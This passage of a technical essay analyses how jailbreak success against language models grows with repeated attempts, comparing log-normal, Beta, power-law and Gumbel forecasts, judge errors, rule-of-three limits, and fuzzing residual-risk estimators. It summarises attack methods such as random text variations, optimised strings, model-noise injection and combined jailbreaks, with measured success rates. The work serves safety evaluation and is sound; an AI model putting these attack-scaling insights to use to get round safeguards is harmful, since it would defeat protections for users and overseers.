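| Qwen 3B, HarmBench classifier | 1.04 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3B, both agree | 1.05 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 7B, Granite Guardian | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 7B, HarmBench classifier | 1.07 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 7B, both agree | 1.05 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The log-normal model did best in every comparison. Biroli also tested the models by fitting them to a random half of the requests and forecasting the other half. With the stricter labels, the log-normal forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.05 to 1.2, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 for the Beta distribution.

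But the log-normal forecast used three times as many answers as the result it predicted. Biroli collected 300 answers to each of 100 variations, or 30,000 per request, while the run with 10,000 variations used one answer to each. The data behind the forecast already showed roughly how hard most of the hard requests were. The comparison is good evidence about the shape of the distribution, but it doesn't show that a tester with 100 attempts per request would get a better forecast from a log-normal than from SABER.

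The two papers' results conflict less than their claims do. Feng and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of ten and measured errors in percentage points, whereas Biroli extrapolated by a factor of 100 and measured errors as ratios. If the true unanswered share is 6% and the forecast is 10%, the success rate is off by four points, but the forecast number of unanswered requests is two-thirds too high. In Biroli's data for the smaller model, the Beta and log-normal forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. Either distribution is usually accurate enough to extrapolate a success rate to ten times as many attempts.

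Biroli's evidence is also narrower in some ways. His five models were all open and had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, while Feng and colleagues included a commercial model. Most of his variations added noise inside the model, which an attacker can do only with a copy of it. He also ran a smaller test with altered characters, on one model and 100 requests. The log-normal shape held up there, but the test stopped at 100 variations. He did not test whether the log-normal forecasts the results of a long text attack on a large commercial model.

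### When growth turns exponential

The curve may also change character altogether. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, studied attacks that add an optimised string of text to each request and then sample many answers. They call this prompt injection, although the string sits in the attacker's own request and not in material the model reads. Without the string, or with a weak one, the unanswered share fell as a power of N. With a strong one, it fell much faster, in line with

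1 − ASR@N = C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN).

If some requests have a p arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of a harmful answer, μ is close to that minimum. If that minimum is one in 1,000, the exponential factor is 0.90 after 100 attempts, which a tester would hardly notice, but 0.37 after 1,000 and about 0.00005 after 10,000. A power law fitted to the first 100 attempts would therefore badly underestimate the attack's success rate over thousands of attempts.

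Halder and colleagues explain the minimum with a simplified model of text generation, in which possible answers fall into safe and unsafe clusters. A weak string makes the unsafe clusters slightly more likely but leaves some requests almost perfectly safe, while a strong string makes unsafe answers noticeably more likely for every request. Their experiments fit this account. Under attack, the curve for Llama 3.2 3B bent away from a power law, while the curve for a stronger OpenAI model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law.

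Biroli's simpler explanation is that in any finite list, the hardest request eventually accounts for most of the remaining failures, as happened with Llama 3 8B. He tested this by drawing random subsets of his list. Each subset followed the log-normal curve until its own hardest request dominated, and larger subsets followed it for longer. If every request had shared the same minimum p, the curve would have become exponential at about the same N however long the list was. For attacks with random noise, this is strong evidence that the exponential ending comes from the list being finite.

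The question remains open for optimised strings, because Biroli did not study them and says that his model does not describe attacks that improve a prompt step by step. A strong string could well give every request a real minimum probability of success. Halder and colleagues found that the change depends on how strong the attack is compared with the model's defences. That fits this explanation, but it also fits a finite list of requests, since a stronger attack raises p for the hardest request and makes that request dominate after fewer attempts. Repeating the subset test on their data would help distinguish the two explanations.

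The two explanations give the same forecast for the requests on the list but different forecasts for untested requests. If the success rate per attempt really has a minimum of one in 1,000, an attacker with 10,000 attempts is almost certain to get an answer to any request of that kind. If the exponential comes from the list, a harder request could still go unanswered, and the curve is steep at the end only because the tester has run out of hard examples.

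### Assumptions behind every forecast

All these methods need independent attempts with a fixed p, so they don't apply to attacks that use earlier answers to choose the next prompt, as Kazdan and colleagues point out. Even repeating the same prompt can break the assumption by accident. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a hundred attempts in one of its own experiments were really one attempt repeated. The prompt never changed, and the model ran at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, so the answers differed only because of tiny irregularities in the computation. Nobody could have noticed this by reading the answers, since each was a genuine output of the model.

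As a quick check, they recommend counting the distinct answers among the N attempts at each request, taking the median over all requests, and dividing it by N. After they raised the temperature and reran the experiments, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main runs. A low ratio is a warning but doesn't prove an error, because a filter that blocks every attempt with the same stock message also produces identical answers. Since a model can word the same refusal in many ways, a high ratio doesn't prove that the runs are sound either.

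Extrapolation also requires the target and the attack to stay the same. Like b, α and β apply only to one model and one list of requests, and Feng and colleagues add that they depend on the attack and the judge. A small change to the attack can greatly change the success rate. When Biroli was choosing how much noise to add for Llama 3.1 8B, the median request had a p of zero at a noise level of 0.013 and 18% at 0.017. A forecast from the lower setting would have been useless for predicting results at the higher one. A developer who updates a model or adds a filter also has to measure the curve again.

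Judge errors distort a forecast more than they distort a single success rate. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals, every request's p appears to be at least 1%, and the curve turns exponential after a few hundred attempts even if the model never gives a harmful answer. Biroli's human audit upheld 14% of Granite Guardian's flags overall. For the 20 hardest requests, it upheld 2 of the 97 flags on answers that no other judge had flagged. The hardest requests determine the end of the curve, so with this judge that part mostly reflected false alarms.

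A stricter judge can miss harmful answers instead. The audit checked 96 answers that both judges had passed and found that 3 of them, about 3%, were harmful. Both judges had passed 3.8 million of the roughly 4 million answers in the run, so if the sample is representative, they missed around 120,000 harmful answers, about four times as many as either of them caught. This figure is very uncertain because the sample is small and the auditors counted partial or degraded harmful content. Still, a strict judge does not give a safe upper limit on the attacker's success.

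The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of distribution. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports that Llama 2 7B was given 50 unchanged harmful requests 100 times each. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted a success on every request, while a model that scored the answers for being specific and convincing counted successes on half the requests. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request. A forecast can accurately predict a judge's verdicts and still be wrong about how often the answers are harmful. For random text variations against Llama 3.1 8B, Feng and colleagues forecast a success rate of 96% with one judge and 89% with the other, and each forecast was within about one percentage point of the rate later measured with the same judge.

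Finally, the list needs enough hard requests that some succeed during the test and others do not. In Feng and colleagues' data, cutting the list from 159 requests to 40 raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.9 points. If nearly all the requests succeed early, the rest of the curve depends on the few that remain, while a forecast can look accurate when most never succeed because there is little change to predict. On a list of 200 HarmBench requests, Biroli found that 86 remained unanswered after 1,950 attempts under the stricter judge, and 135 when both judges had to agree. Log-normal, Beta and power-law forecasts were all within about 10% of the true unanswered share, so the results barely distinguished between them. Any estimate for the requests that never succeeded is based on the pattern among those that did, so a tester who has seen no successes has no pattern to fit.

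## What a test that finds nothing says about a larger attacker

Strong safety claims usually rest on tests that found no failures. A tester who has seen only refusals can still work out how large p, the chance of success per attempt, could plausibly be, and from that an upper limit on an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once. Without further assumptions, this limit is useful only if the attacker makes far fewer attempts than she did.

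### The rule of three

To find the largest plausible p, set the chance that all n attempts fail to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If p were any higher, the tester would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean test, so she can say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n. This confidence level is different from a 95% probability that p is below 3/n, which would also depend on how plausible she found each value of p before the test.

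An attacker who makes N attempts succeeds with a probability of at most N × p, so the limit on the attacker's chance is about 3N/n. When 3N/n is large, the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(N/n), is more useful. Here are both for a tester who has made a million clean attempts at one request:

| Attacker's attempts (N) | 3N/n | Exact limit on the attacker's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 3% |
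| 100,000 | 30% | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | 300% | 95% |

An attacker who makes only as many attempts as the tester could therefore have a 95% chance of success. The test can't rule this out, although the true chance may be much lower, since p may be far below the limit or even zero. To bound the attacker's chance at 1%, the tester needs about 300 times as many attempts as the attacker. If N is 10,000, that is about 3 million clean attempts at the same request.

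Some common statistical methods hide this uncertainty. One method estimates the margin of error by drawing new samples at random from the results, but if every result is a failure, the new samples contain only failures and the margin is zero. Zhang and colleagues had this problem with a set of jailbreak tests that had no successes, and gave an exact upper limit of 3.6% instead. A hundred trials with no successes produce that limit if the 5% chance of error is split equally between the two ends of the interval. The rule of three, which puts all 5% at the upper end, would give 3%.

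The limit also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the judge missed no harmful answers. If the judge catches only one harmful answer in five, which is roughly what Biroli's small audit implied for two strict judges, the limit rises from 3/n to 15/n, and the number of attempts needed rises from 3 million to 15 million.

### Millions of attempts for every request

Hughes and colleagues made at most 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests against each text model, or 1.59 million per model. Three million attempts at each request would total 477 million, and would give 95% confidence only for each request separately. If p were exactly at the limit for all 159 requests, the test would still find nothing for about eight of them. For 95% confidence in all the limits at once, the tester would need about 8 million attempts per request, or 1.3 billion in total.

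She can't save effort by pooling the requests. Suppose she spreads 3 million clean attempts evenly over the list, about 19,000 per request. If she draws the requests at random, the average p is below one in a million with 95% confidence. But if one request had a p of 159 in a million and all the others had zero, the average would still be only one in a million, and 10,000 attempts at that request would give an attacker an 80% chance of success.

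A fuzzer doesn't have this problem, because each input tests for every bug in the program at once. If n random inputs cause no crash, the chance that the next input triggers any bug is at most about 3/n. Inputs also take little compute to run, and a crash is easy to recognise. With language models, even a judge that wrongly flagged one refusal in 1,000 would leave people with 3,000 answers to review for each request.

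A test that finds one real success still gives an upper limit on how often the model fails. The limit is about 4.7/n after one success in n attempts, and about 6.3/n after two. A tester who wants to allow for one success can plan 4.7 million attempts instead of 3 million and keep the limit at about one in a million. If a success does occur, she can no longer claim that the model always refuses.

### Estimating the unseen from what appeared once

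A test that finds no bugs can still show how often the fuzzer reached each part of the program. It may have reached thousands of parts, some millions of times and others only once. The rarely reached parts indicate how much the fuzzer has yet to discover. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed this idea while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher.

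The Good–Turing estimate is the number of species seen exactly once, called singletons, divided by the number of inputs. To see why it works, let p_i be the probability that an input belongs to species i. The next input is the first of its species with probability

Σ p_i × (1 − p_i)ⁿ,

because the fuzzer must have missed the species n times and then hit it. The expected number of singletons is Σ n × p_i × (1 − p_i)^(n−1), since any one of the n inputs could have been the hit. Dividing by n gives almost the same sum, with one factor of (1 − p_i) fewer. The estimate is therefore very slightly too high on average, and it requires no assumption about how the probabilities are distributed.

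In the earlier example with 32 flaws, a thousand attempts leave about 1.4 singletons on average, so the next attempt has about a 0.14% chance of revealing a new flaw. After a million attempts, the expected number of singletons is still about 1.4, but the chance is a thousand times smaller. One would expect the number of singletons to stay steady if each doubling of the number of attempts finds the same number of new flaws.

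*STADS* applies the estimate to a week-long AFL run on libjpeg-turbo, an image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had followed 447 paths through the code exactly once. The estimated chance of a new path was about 7 in a million per input, or one new path every minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had been followed exactly once, and the expected wait for a new path was 15 minutes. AFL's own display of the time since the last new path would have suggested that new paths were coming faster, since it showed 18 minutes at 12 hours and 31 seconds at 24 hours.

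AFL found no crashes that week. Böhme uses the chance of discovering a new path as an upper limit on the residual risk, which is the chance that the next input triggers a bug nobody has found. The limit holds because an input that triggers a new bug also counts as a new species.

For a blackbox fuzzer that ran 124.8 million inputs without a crash, the rule of three would put the chance of a crash below 2.4 in 100 million. That is much lower than the Good–Turing estimate for new paths, which is about 76 in 100 million. But the rule of three requires a fixed probability, and AFL's can change because it saves useful inputs as seeds. A new path may lead AFL to code where crashes are much more common, so the rate of new paths is an important warning sign even when nothing has crashed.

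The Good–Turing estimate also applies only to the next input. Böhme imagines a client who demands that this risk be at most one in 100 million. At the speed of the libjpeg-turbo campaign, AFL generates 100 million inputs in about 19 hours. An attacker with 100 machines running at that speed would need less than 12 minutes, so a risk that seems negligible for one input can be substantial over a whole attack.

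### A fuzzer that learns during the test

Böhme also estimated how many paths AFL had yet to find, based on how many had appeared once and how many twice. After 24 hours the estimate was about 107, but AFL had found roughly 300 more by the end of the week. Ecologists treat this kind of estimate as a minimum, which may explain part of the gap. The way AFL learns may also explain some of it.

Suppose a fuzzer makes 100 million inputs without a crash before one gets past a difficult check. It saves that input as a seed, and one in 10,000 altered copies of the seed causes a crash. Just before the fuzzer found the seed, the rule of three would have put the chance of a crash below 3 in 100 million per input. Soon afterwards, the chance may be thousands of times higher, because the fuzzer is now altering a seed it didn't have when it made the earlier inputs.

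*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing greatly understate the risk in greybox campaigns, though *STADS* had earlier reported reasonably low bias for AFL. An engineer who stops when the estimate falls below an acceptable level may have needed to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to fall that low. The 2021 paper introduced two kinds of estimator that account for the fuzzer's learning.

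According to *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), the Good–Turing estimate can also be too high. Testers often count pieces of code instead of whole paths, and one input can reach many new pieces at once. In the paper's invented example, the hundredth input enters a long, rarely used branch, and the number of pieces seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by the 100 inputs gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one piece seen exactly once. There are three of these inputs, so the estimate is 3%.

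They compared the two methods on eight programs, using AFL++ modified to work as a blackbox fuzzer. The new method's median error was a fifth of Good–Turing's. For the database program SQLite, the chance of reaching new code fell to one in 10,000 after about 5.5 hours on average. The new estimate reached that level about 20 minutes later. Good–Turing's did not reach it within 24 hours in any of the 20 runs.

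Both methods were far less accurate at estimating the chance of finding a bug, because most newly reached code contains no bug. Lee and Böhme tested them on four programs with bugs that the fuzzer could find within a day. The new method's average error ranged from 39 to 348 times the true risk across the programs, compared with 124 to 3,557 times for Good–Turing. Both methods err on the side of caution by overestimating the risk, but a tester who relies on them could keep testing long after the risk had become acceptable.

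The results for greybox fuzzing were less reassuring. One of the 2021 estimators counts only singletons that have appeared since the fuzzer last saved a seed. In Lee and Böhme's tests, it was typically about 2,600 times too low. The other averages separate estimates for each seed, giving more weight to seeds the fuzzer is likely to choose. It was typically about 70 times too high, and Lee and Böhme's improved version about 33 times too high. One reason for these overestimates is that a seed the fuzzer has not yet tried counts as having a 50% chance of leading to new code. The second kind of estimator is safer for deciding when to stop because it overestimates the risk, but neither kind gives a precise figure for the risk that remains.

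### Five bugs and an attacker with 100 times more machines

Böhme and Falk used their law about new bugs to extrapolate from a tester's discoveries to an attacker's. In their opening example, Google's 25,000 machines have stopped finding new critical bugs, so Google increases the number to 2.5 million and finds and fixes five in a month. They suggest that an attacker with 100 times as many machines as Google would find at most five unknown critical bugs in a month, and that an attacker with twice as many would have at most about a 15% chance of finding one.

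The first answer follows from the law, under which each hundredfold increase finds the same number of bugs. The second doesn't seem to. If a hundredfold increase finds five bugs, a doubling should find

5 × log 2 / log 100 ≈ 0.75 bugs.

If bugs turn up independently, an expected 0.75 bugs means about a 53% chance of finding at least one. The 15% figure matches log 2 / log 100 before multiplying by five. It would be right if the hundredfold increase had found one bug.

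Even 0.75 may be too low, because it treats the attack as a continuation of Google's campaign. An attacker who starts from scratch with twice Google's machines for a month adds two months' worth of Google's inputs to the month's worth Google has already run, which triples the total. The expected number of new bugs is 5 × log 3 / log 100, or about 1.2, and the chance of at least one is about 70%. An attacker with only as many machines as Google could expect 0.75 new bugs, because their random choices would be different. For an attacker with 100 times as many machines, starting from scratch barely changes the expected number.

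Five bugs are also a small sample. An expected number between about 1.6 and 11.7 could plausibly have produced five. Under the simpler calculation, the attacker with twice as many machines would have about a 22% chance at the low end of that range and an 83% chance at the high end.

The calculation also works if Google finds nothing. If the expected number of bugs were three, the chance of finding none would be about 5%, so the rule of three puts an upper limit of three on the expected number for a hundredfold increase. A doubling could be expected to find at most 0.45 bugs, with at most a 36% chance of finding any. For an attacker who starts afresh, the limits are about 0.7 bugs and 51%. Without the law, the rule of three would allow this attacker a chance of more than 99%. The law lowers the limit by adding the assumption that bugs just beyond Google's reach are no more numerous than those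 just within it.

These calculations assume that both sides use the same fuzzer. Spring (2023) offers some support for this in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, arguing that attackers and defenders have essentially the same tools. Spring also argues that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is practically unlimited, partly because a program that uses a few gigabytes of memory has far too many possible states to check. That is a good reason not to assume that five fixed bugs were the last five, but it doesn't show how many inputs it would take to find the next one. Spring also leaves open whether defenders could make finding the next one cost more than it is worth.

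### What prior knowledge can add

A tester of language models can also improve on the rule of three by making assumptions about p. She starts with a distribution of plausible values, gives less weight to those that would have made a clean test unlikely, and averages the attacker's chance of success over the reweighted distribution. If she starts by treating all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the attacker's chance after n clean attempts is N/(n + N + 1).

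The table compares the results of different assumptions after 1,000 clean attempts at one request. The first row is the limit with no assumption, and the others are average chances:

| Assumption about p | Attacker makes 1,000 attempts | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (95% limit) | 95% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1 | 50% | 91% | 99.9% |
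| Beta distribution with α = 0.37 | 23% | 59% | 92% |
| Equally likely to lie in any tenfold band from 1 down to one in a trillion | 3% | 12% | 34% |

The third row uses the α that Feng and colleagues fitted to attacks on GPT-4.1-mini with random text variations. That α would suit a new request to the same model that resembles those on their list. The last row uses the same even spread as Böhme and Falk's simulated bugs.

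With the same test and the same attacker, the answer for a million attempts ranges from 34% to almost 100%. The answer in the last row depends heavily on the lowest value p can take. It rises from 34% to 52% if the bands end at one in a billion instead of one in a trillion, and a thousand attempts provide no information about which limit is right.

Prior knowledge therefore helps most when it comes from separate evidence, such as earlier tests of similar requests, but even then it may not fit. Zhang and colleagues tried to extend their results beyond 100 attempts with a Beta distribution. Because many requests had not succeeded in the test, they added a group of requests that never succeed. The fitted model did not reproduce a result they had already measured, so they drew no conclusions about larger attacks.

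A run of refusals is also weak evidence that the model has learned to exclude some answers completely, which would make p exactly zero. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* interprets its results from repeating unchanged requests as a sign that training makes unsafe answers less likely without removing them. That does not prove that p is above zero for every request.

### Measuring probabilities too small to observe

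When a model refuses, a developer can still calculate how likely it was to write a particular harmful answer word for word, by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each token of that answer. This works even if the result is one in a trillion, too low for testing to be likely to produce the answer.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such measurements to forecast failures among many more queries than they had tested. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a particular behaviour. If an attacker sends random queries once each, p is the average of their elicitation probabilities, and a few very effective queries can account for most of that average. A small test probably includes none of them.

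To forecast how effective they are, Jones and colleagues turned to extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. They assumed one of these, called the Gumbel distribution, for the score

−log(−log(elicitation probability)).

The score then rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The line was fitted to the ten highest scores in the test and extended. On this line, the negative logarithm of the highest elicitation probability falls as a power of the number of queries.

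For example, suppose the highest elicitation probability is about 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. Each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another quarter, to 4.5 at 10,000 queries and about 3.4 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would therefore draw the harmful answer about once in 2,400 tries, compared with once in a million for the worst of the 1,000 tested.

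In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues tested requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. Jones and colleagues fitted their line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training.

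The Gumbel forecasts had an average error of 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. The Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so if that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, some of the rest must have been off by factors of thousands. With 900 test queries and 90,000 later ones, 86% were within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

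For a safety claim, the more relevant forecast is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the attacker sends every query once. Jones and colleagues forecast this for up to 500,000 queries. With 1,000 test queries, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. If a developer forecasts a 0.1% chance and is off by that much, the true chance could be 2%. The chance of at least one harmful answer could also be high even when no single query was likely to produce one.

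The failure of the simpler method, sometimes called log-normal, doesn't contradict Biroli's results. Those results depended on the hardest requests, while Jones and colleagues were forecasting the most effective queries, which are at the opposite end of the distribution.

Most of these forecasts concerned one exact wording of a harmful answer, although a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query and checked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by an average of 17 percentage points. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted when that probability would pass 50%. But sampling can again miss rare harmful answers, because a query that produces none in 100 samples could still have an elicitation probability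 of nearly 3%.

The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the later ones and that attackers don't adapt their queries to the model's answers. Each line depends on only ten queries, so a different test set can change the forecast considerably. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by up to about three orders of magnitude, but a widely used model may receive billions of queries a day. They expect the method to work at that scale but haven't tested it there. They leave estimates of uncertainty to later work, so the forecast doesn't yet have a confidence limit.

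### Attackers who use a different method

A common objection to all these limits is that random testing protects only against random attackers. This is correct in the sense that p depends on the method of attack as well as on the model or program. *STADS* acknowledges this for fuzzing, where the estimates apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate from its seeds.

The tester can extend the limit to an attacker who uses a different method if she knows how much the two methods differ. If the attacker is at most k times as likely as the tester to try any given input, then the attacker's p is at most k times hers, and the rule of three gives a limit of 3k/n. If k is small, the tester can bring the limit back to 3/n by making k times as many attempts.

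But k can be very large. For the program that crashes on "bad!", a fuzzer that generates random characters needs 4.3 billion attempts on average, while one that alters the seed "bad?" needs about 1,000, so k is about 4 million. An attacker with that seed needs far fewer attempts than the random test would suggest.

Prior knowledge and measured probabilities can extend a limit to more attempts, but to extend it to a different method, the tester has to include that method in the test. If she picks one of ten known methods at random for each attempt, with equal probability, an attacker who uses any one of them, or any fixed mixture, has a k of at most 10. To put a 1% limit on that attacker's chance of success in 10,000 attempts, she needs about 30 million clean attempts at the request.

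She could also search directly for the input most likely to succeed. Jones and colleagues warn that this can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss common ones if the search covers the wrong area or gets stuck. So a search that finds nothing doesn't give a numerical limit like 3/n, even though it may be a harder test than millions of random attempts.

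## What changes when the attacker searches better

Both scaling laws apply to someone who keeps generating attempts in the same way. Böhme and Falk state theirs for "the same non-deterministic fuzzer", and the constants in the jailbreak law apply to one kind of random variation. An attacker who finds a better way of generating attempts raises p, and the tester's old curve doesn't show by how much.

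When p is small, raising it tenfold has the same effect as making ten times as many attempts. For example, a thousand inputs have a 9.5% chance of finding a bug when p is one in 10,000. Ten thousand inputs have a 63% chance, and so do a thousand inputs from a better fuzzer that raises p to one in 1,000.

If a method multiplied every p by ten, the curve would keep its shape and move left by a factor of ten. In a program that yields one new bug each time the number of attempts doubles, the attacker would gain about 3.3 bugs. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate after 10,000 attempts would rise from 78% to 88% under the fitted power law.

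Real improvements can raise p by a factor of millions for some targets and lower it for others, so they change the shape of the curve as well as its position. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, the attack that did better on the first attempt had fallen behind by the fifteenth.

### Better fuzzers

Cornelius Aschermann, a practitioner who responded to Böhme and Falk, pointed out that the difficulty of finding a bug isn't fixed, and that better feedback and better ways of altering inputs can reduce the work "by orders of magnitude". His example was a fuzzer that uses a grammar, a description of the program's input format.

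Suppose a program rejects any file that doesn't begin with four particular bytes. A fuzzer that generates random bytes gets past this check about once in 4.3 billion inputs, while a fuzzer that uses a grammar for the format gets past it every time. For every bug behind the check, the grammar raises p by a factor of 4.3 billion. But if the second fuzzer sends only valid files, it will never find a bug in how the program rejects invalid ones.

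Feedback can help even more, and its advantage grows as the search gets harder. In the earlier "bad!" example, a greybox fuzzer needed about 10,000 attempts and a blackbox fuzzer 4.3 billion. If the program checked for eight characters in the same way, the greybox fuzzer would need about 74,000 attempts and the blackbox fuzzer about 18 quintillion. Each extra character multiplies the blackbox fuzzer's work by 256 but less than doubles the greybox fuzzer's.

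A method that raises p can still leave the attacker worse off if it is slow. If it raises p a hundredfold but takes a thousand times as long to produce each input, the attacker will need ten times as long on average to succeed. Böhme and Falk cite an earlier argument that even the most effective technique is less efficient than blackbox fuzzing if it spends too long on each test.

Some methods choose inputs systematically instead of at random. Symbolic execution, for example, works out from the code which inputs lead down which path, and ideally never takes the same path twice. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ doesn't apply to it, so neither does Böhme and Falk's explanation of the exponential law.

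Not every new fuzzer brings a large gain. Schiller (2026) argues in *Open Challenges in the Field of Fuzzing* that progress in practice appears to have stalled despite many new tools, and that the real-world effect of their complex techniques remains unclear. Gains of several orders of magnitude are most likely where something specific, such as a format check, was blocking the old fuzzer.

### Language models that read the code

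A fuzzer has to find the right input by chance, whereas a language model can read the source code, guess where a mistake might be and write an input to test the guess.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected companies and open-source developers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe using it to look for unknown bugs. In an environment isolated from the internet, they gave the model a program with its source code and asked it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check possible bugs and wrote a report. Each run focused on a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain bugs. In a final run, the model judged whether each reported bug was real and important.

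One of the discoveries was a 16-year-old vulnerability in the video tool FFmpeg, which researchers have fuzzed so heavily that whole papers discuss how to do it. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic, automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without exposing the problem. The program fails only when a single video frame contains an enormous number of separate sections, and ordinary video has a handful. By the rule of three, five million harmless random runs would put p below about six in ten million. That bound may be correct for the fuzzers, but it doesn't apply to a model that can work out from the code which input to write.

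Carlini and colleagues also reported that a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000. The runs found a 27-year-old bug that lets an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings. If there were about 40 findings, they cost an average of less than $500 each. The run that found the 27-year-old bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several other important vulnerabilities.

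Changing the model made a large difference even when the number of runs stayed the same. Carlini and colleagues ran three models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in programs from OSS-Fuzz. They graded the worst crash in each run from one (a basic crash) to five (full control of the program). Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 each caused between 250 and 275 crashes at the two lowest grades and a single crash at grade three. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest grades and took full control of ten programs.

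The gap was wider in a test of whether a model could turn known Firefox vulnerabilities into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. If both models made the same number of attempts, the average p was about ninety times higher for Mythos Preview.

### The start of a new curve

These results don't break the exponential law, which assumes that the fuzzer stays the same. But they could look like a break to someone who had watched only the old fuzzer. Take the earlier program with 32 flaws, and suppose a tester has found and fixed the 20 most likely ones. The table shows how many of the remaining 12 an attacker can expect to find with the tester's method, and with a method that makes every flaw 1,024 times as likely to turn up:

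| Attempts | New flaws, tester's method | New flaws, better method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 3.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.09 | 6.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.8 | 10.0 |

The better method finds as many flaws in a thousand attempts as the old one finds in a million. After that, each tenfold increase in attempts adds about three more flaws, the same rate at which the tester found the first 20.

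It is still unclear whether language models follow a curve like this. The figures for OpenBSD and FFmpeg are each totals for one budget, and we would need results at several budgets to see how the number of findings grows with compute. There are some signs of diminishing returns. Carlini and colleagues assigned each run a different file partly to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, which suggests that some bugs are much easier for the model to find than others. Starting with the most promising files should also make later runs less productive. Carlini and colleagues report thousands of serious vulnerabilities from about a month of work, but these are spread over many programs, most of which the model had probably only begun to search.

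In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek argues that each new tool finds bugs that were previously out of reach and exposes others that still are. He writes for AISLE, which sells AI bug-finding tools, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion. He reports that different tools run on the same code find sets of bugs that barely overlap. FFmpeg seems to fit his account. In August 2026, four months after Anthropic's announcement, AISLE announced 21 security issues in it, and later that month it announced a flaw that had survived for 19 years.

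If the tools' findings really overlap so little, a tester who has almost stopped finding anything new with one tool may start making new findings quickly after switching to another.

### Two jailbreaks combined

The clearest jailbreak evidence comes from Hughes and colleagues, who combined random variations with a second technique. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, random variations alone needed about 6,000 attempts per request to reach a success rate of 74%. The combination needed 274, or about one attempt for every 22. (The paper describes this as a 28-fold improvement, which doesn't match its own figures.)

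The second technique succeeded on only 6.3% of the requests when used alone. A tester who tried it only that way might have missed how much it could add to another attack.

A similar combination raised the final success rate against GPT-4o from 86% to 97%. According to the power law fitted to GPT-4o's earlier results, random variations alone would need 60 to 70 times as many attempts to make the same gain. Hughes and colleagues report their largest improvement, 250-fold, for an attack with audio.

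Success rates close to 100% can hide how much better one attack is than another. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary random variations with an attack that also rewrites the request in another format. Within 100 attempts, the ordinary variations succeeded on 89% of requests against a Llama model and 92% against a Qwen model. The reformatted requests did only slightly better, at 95% and 96%. But a single reformatted attempt worked about half the time on both models, compared with 11% on Llama and 17% on Qwen for a single ordinary variation.

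The difference became obvious once the researchers added a defence called SAGE. On a larger Llama model with this defence, a single reformatted request succeeded on 3.2% of the list, and ordinary random variations succeeded on 2.0%. Many random variations of the reformatted request succeeded on 22%, about four times the sum of the two separate results.

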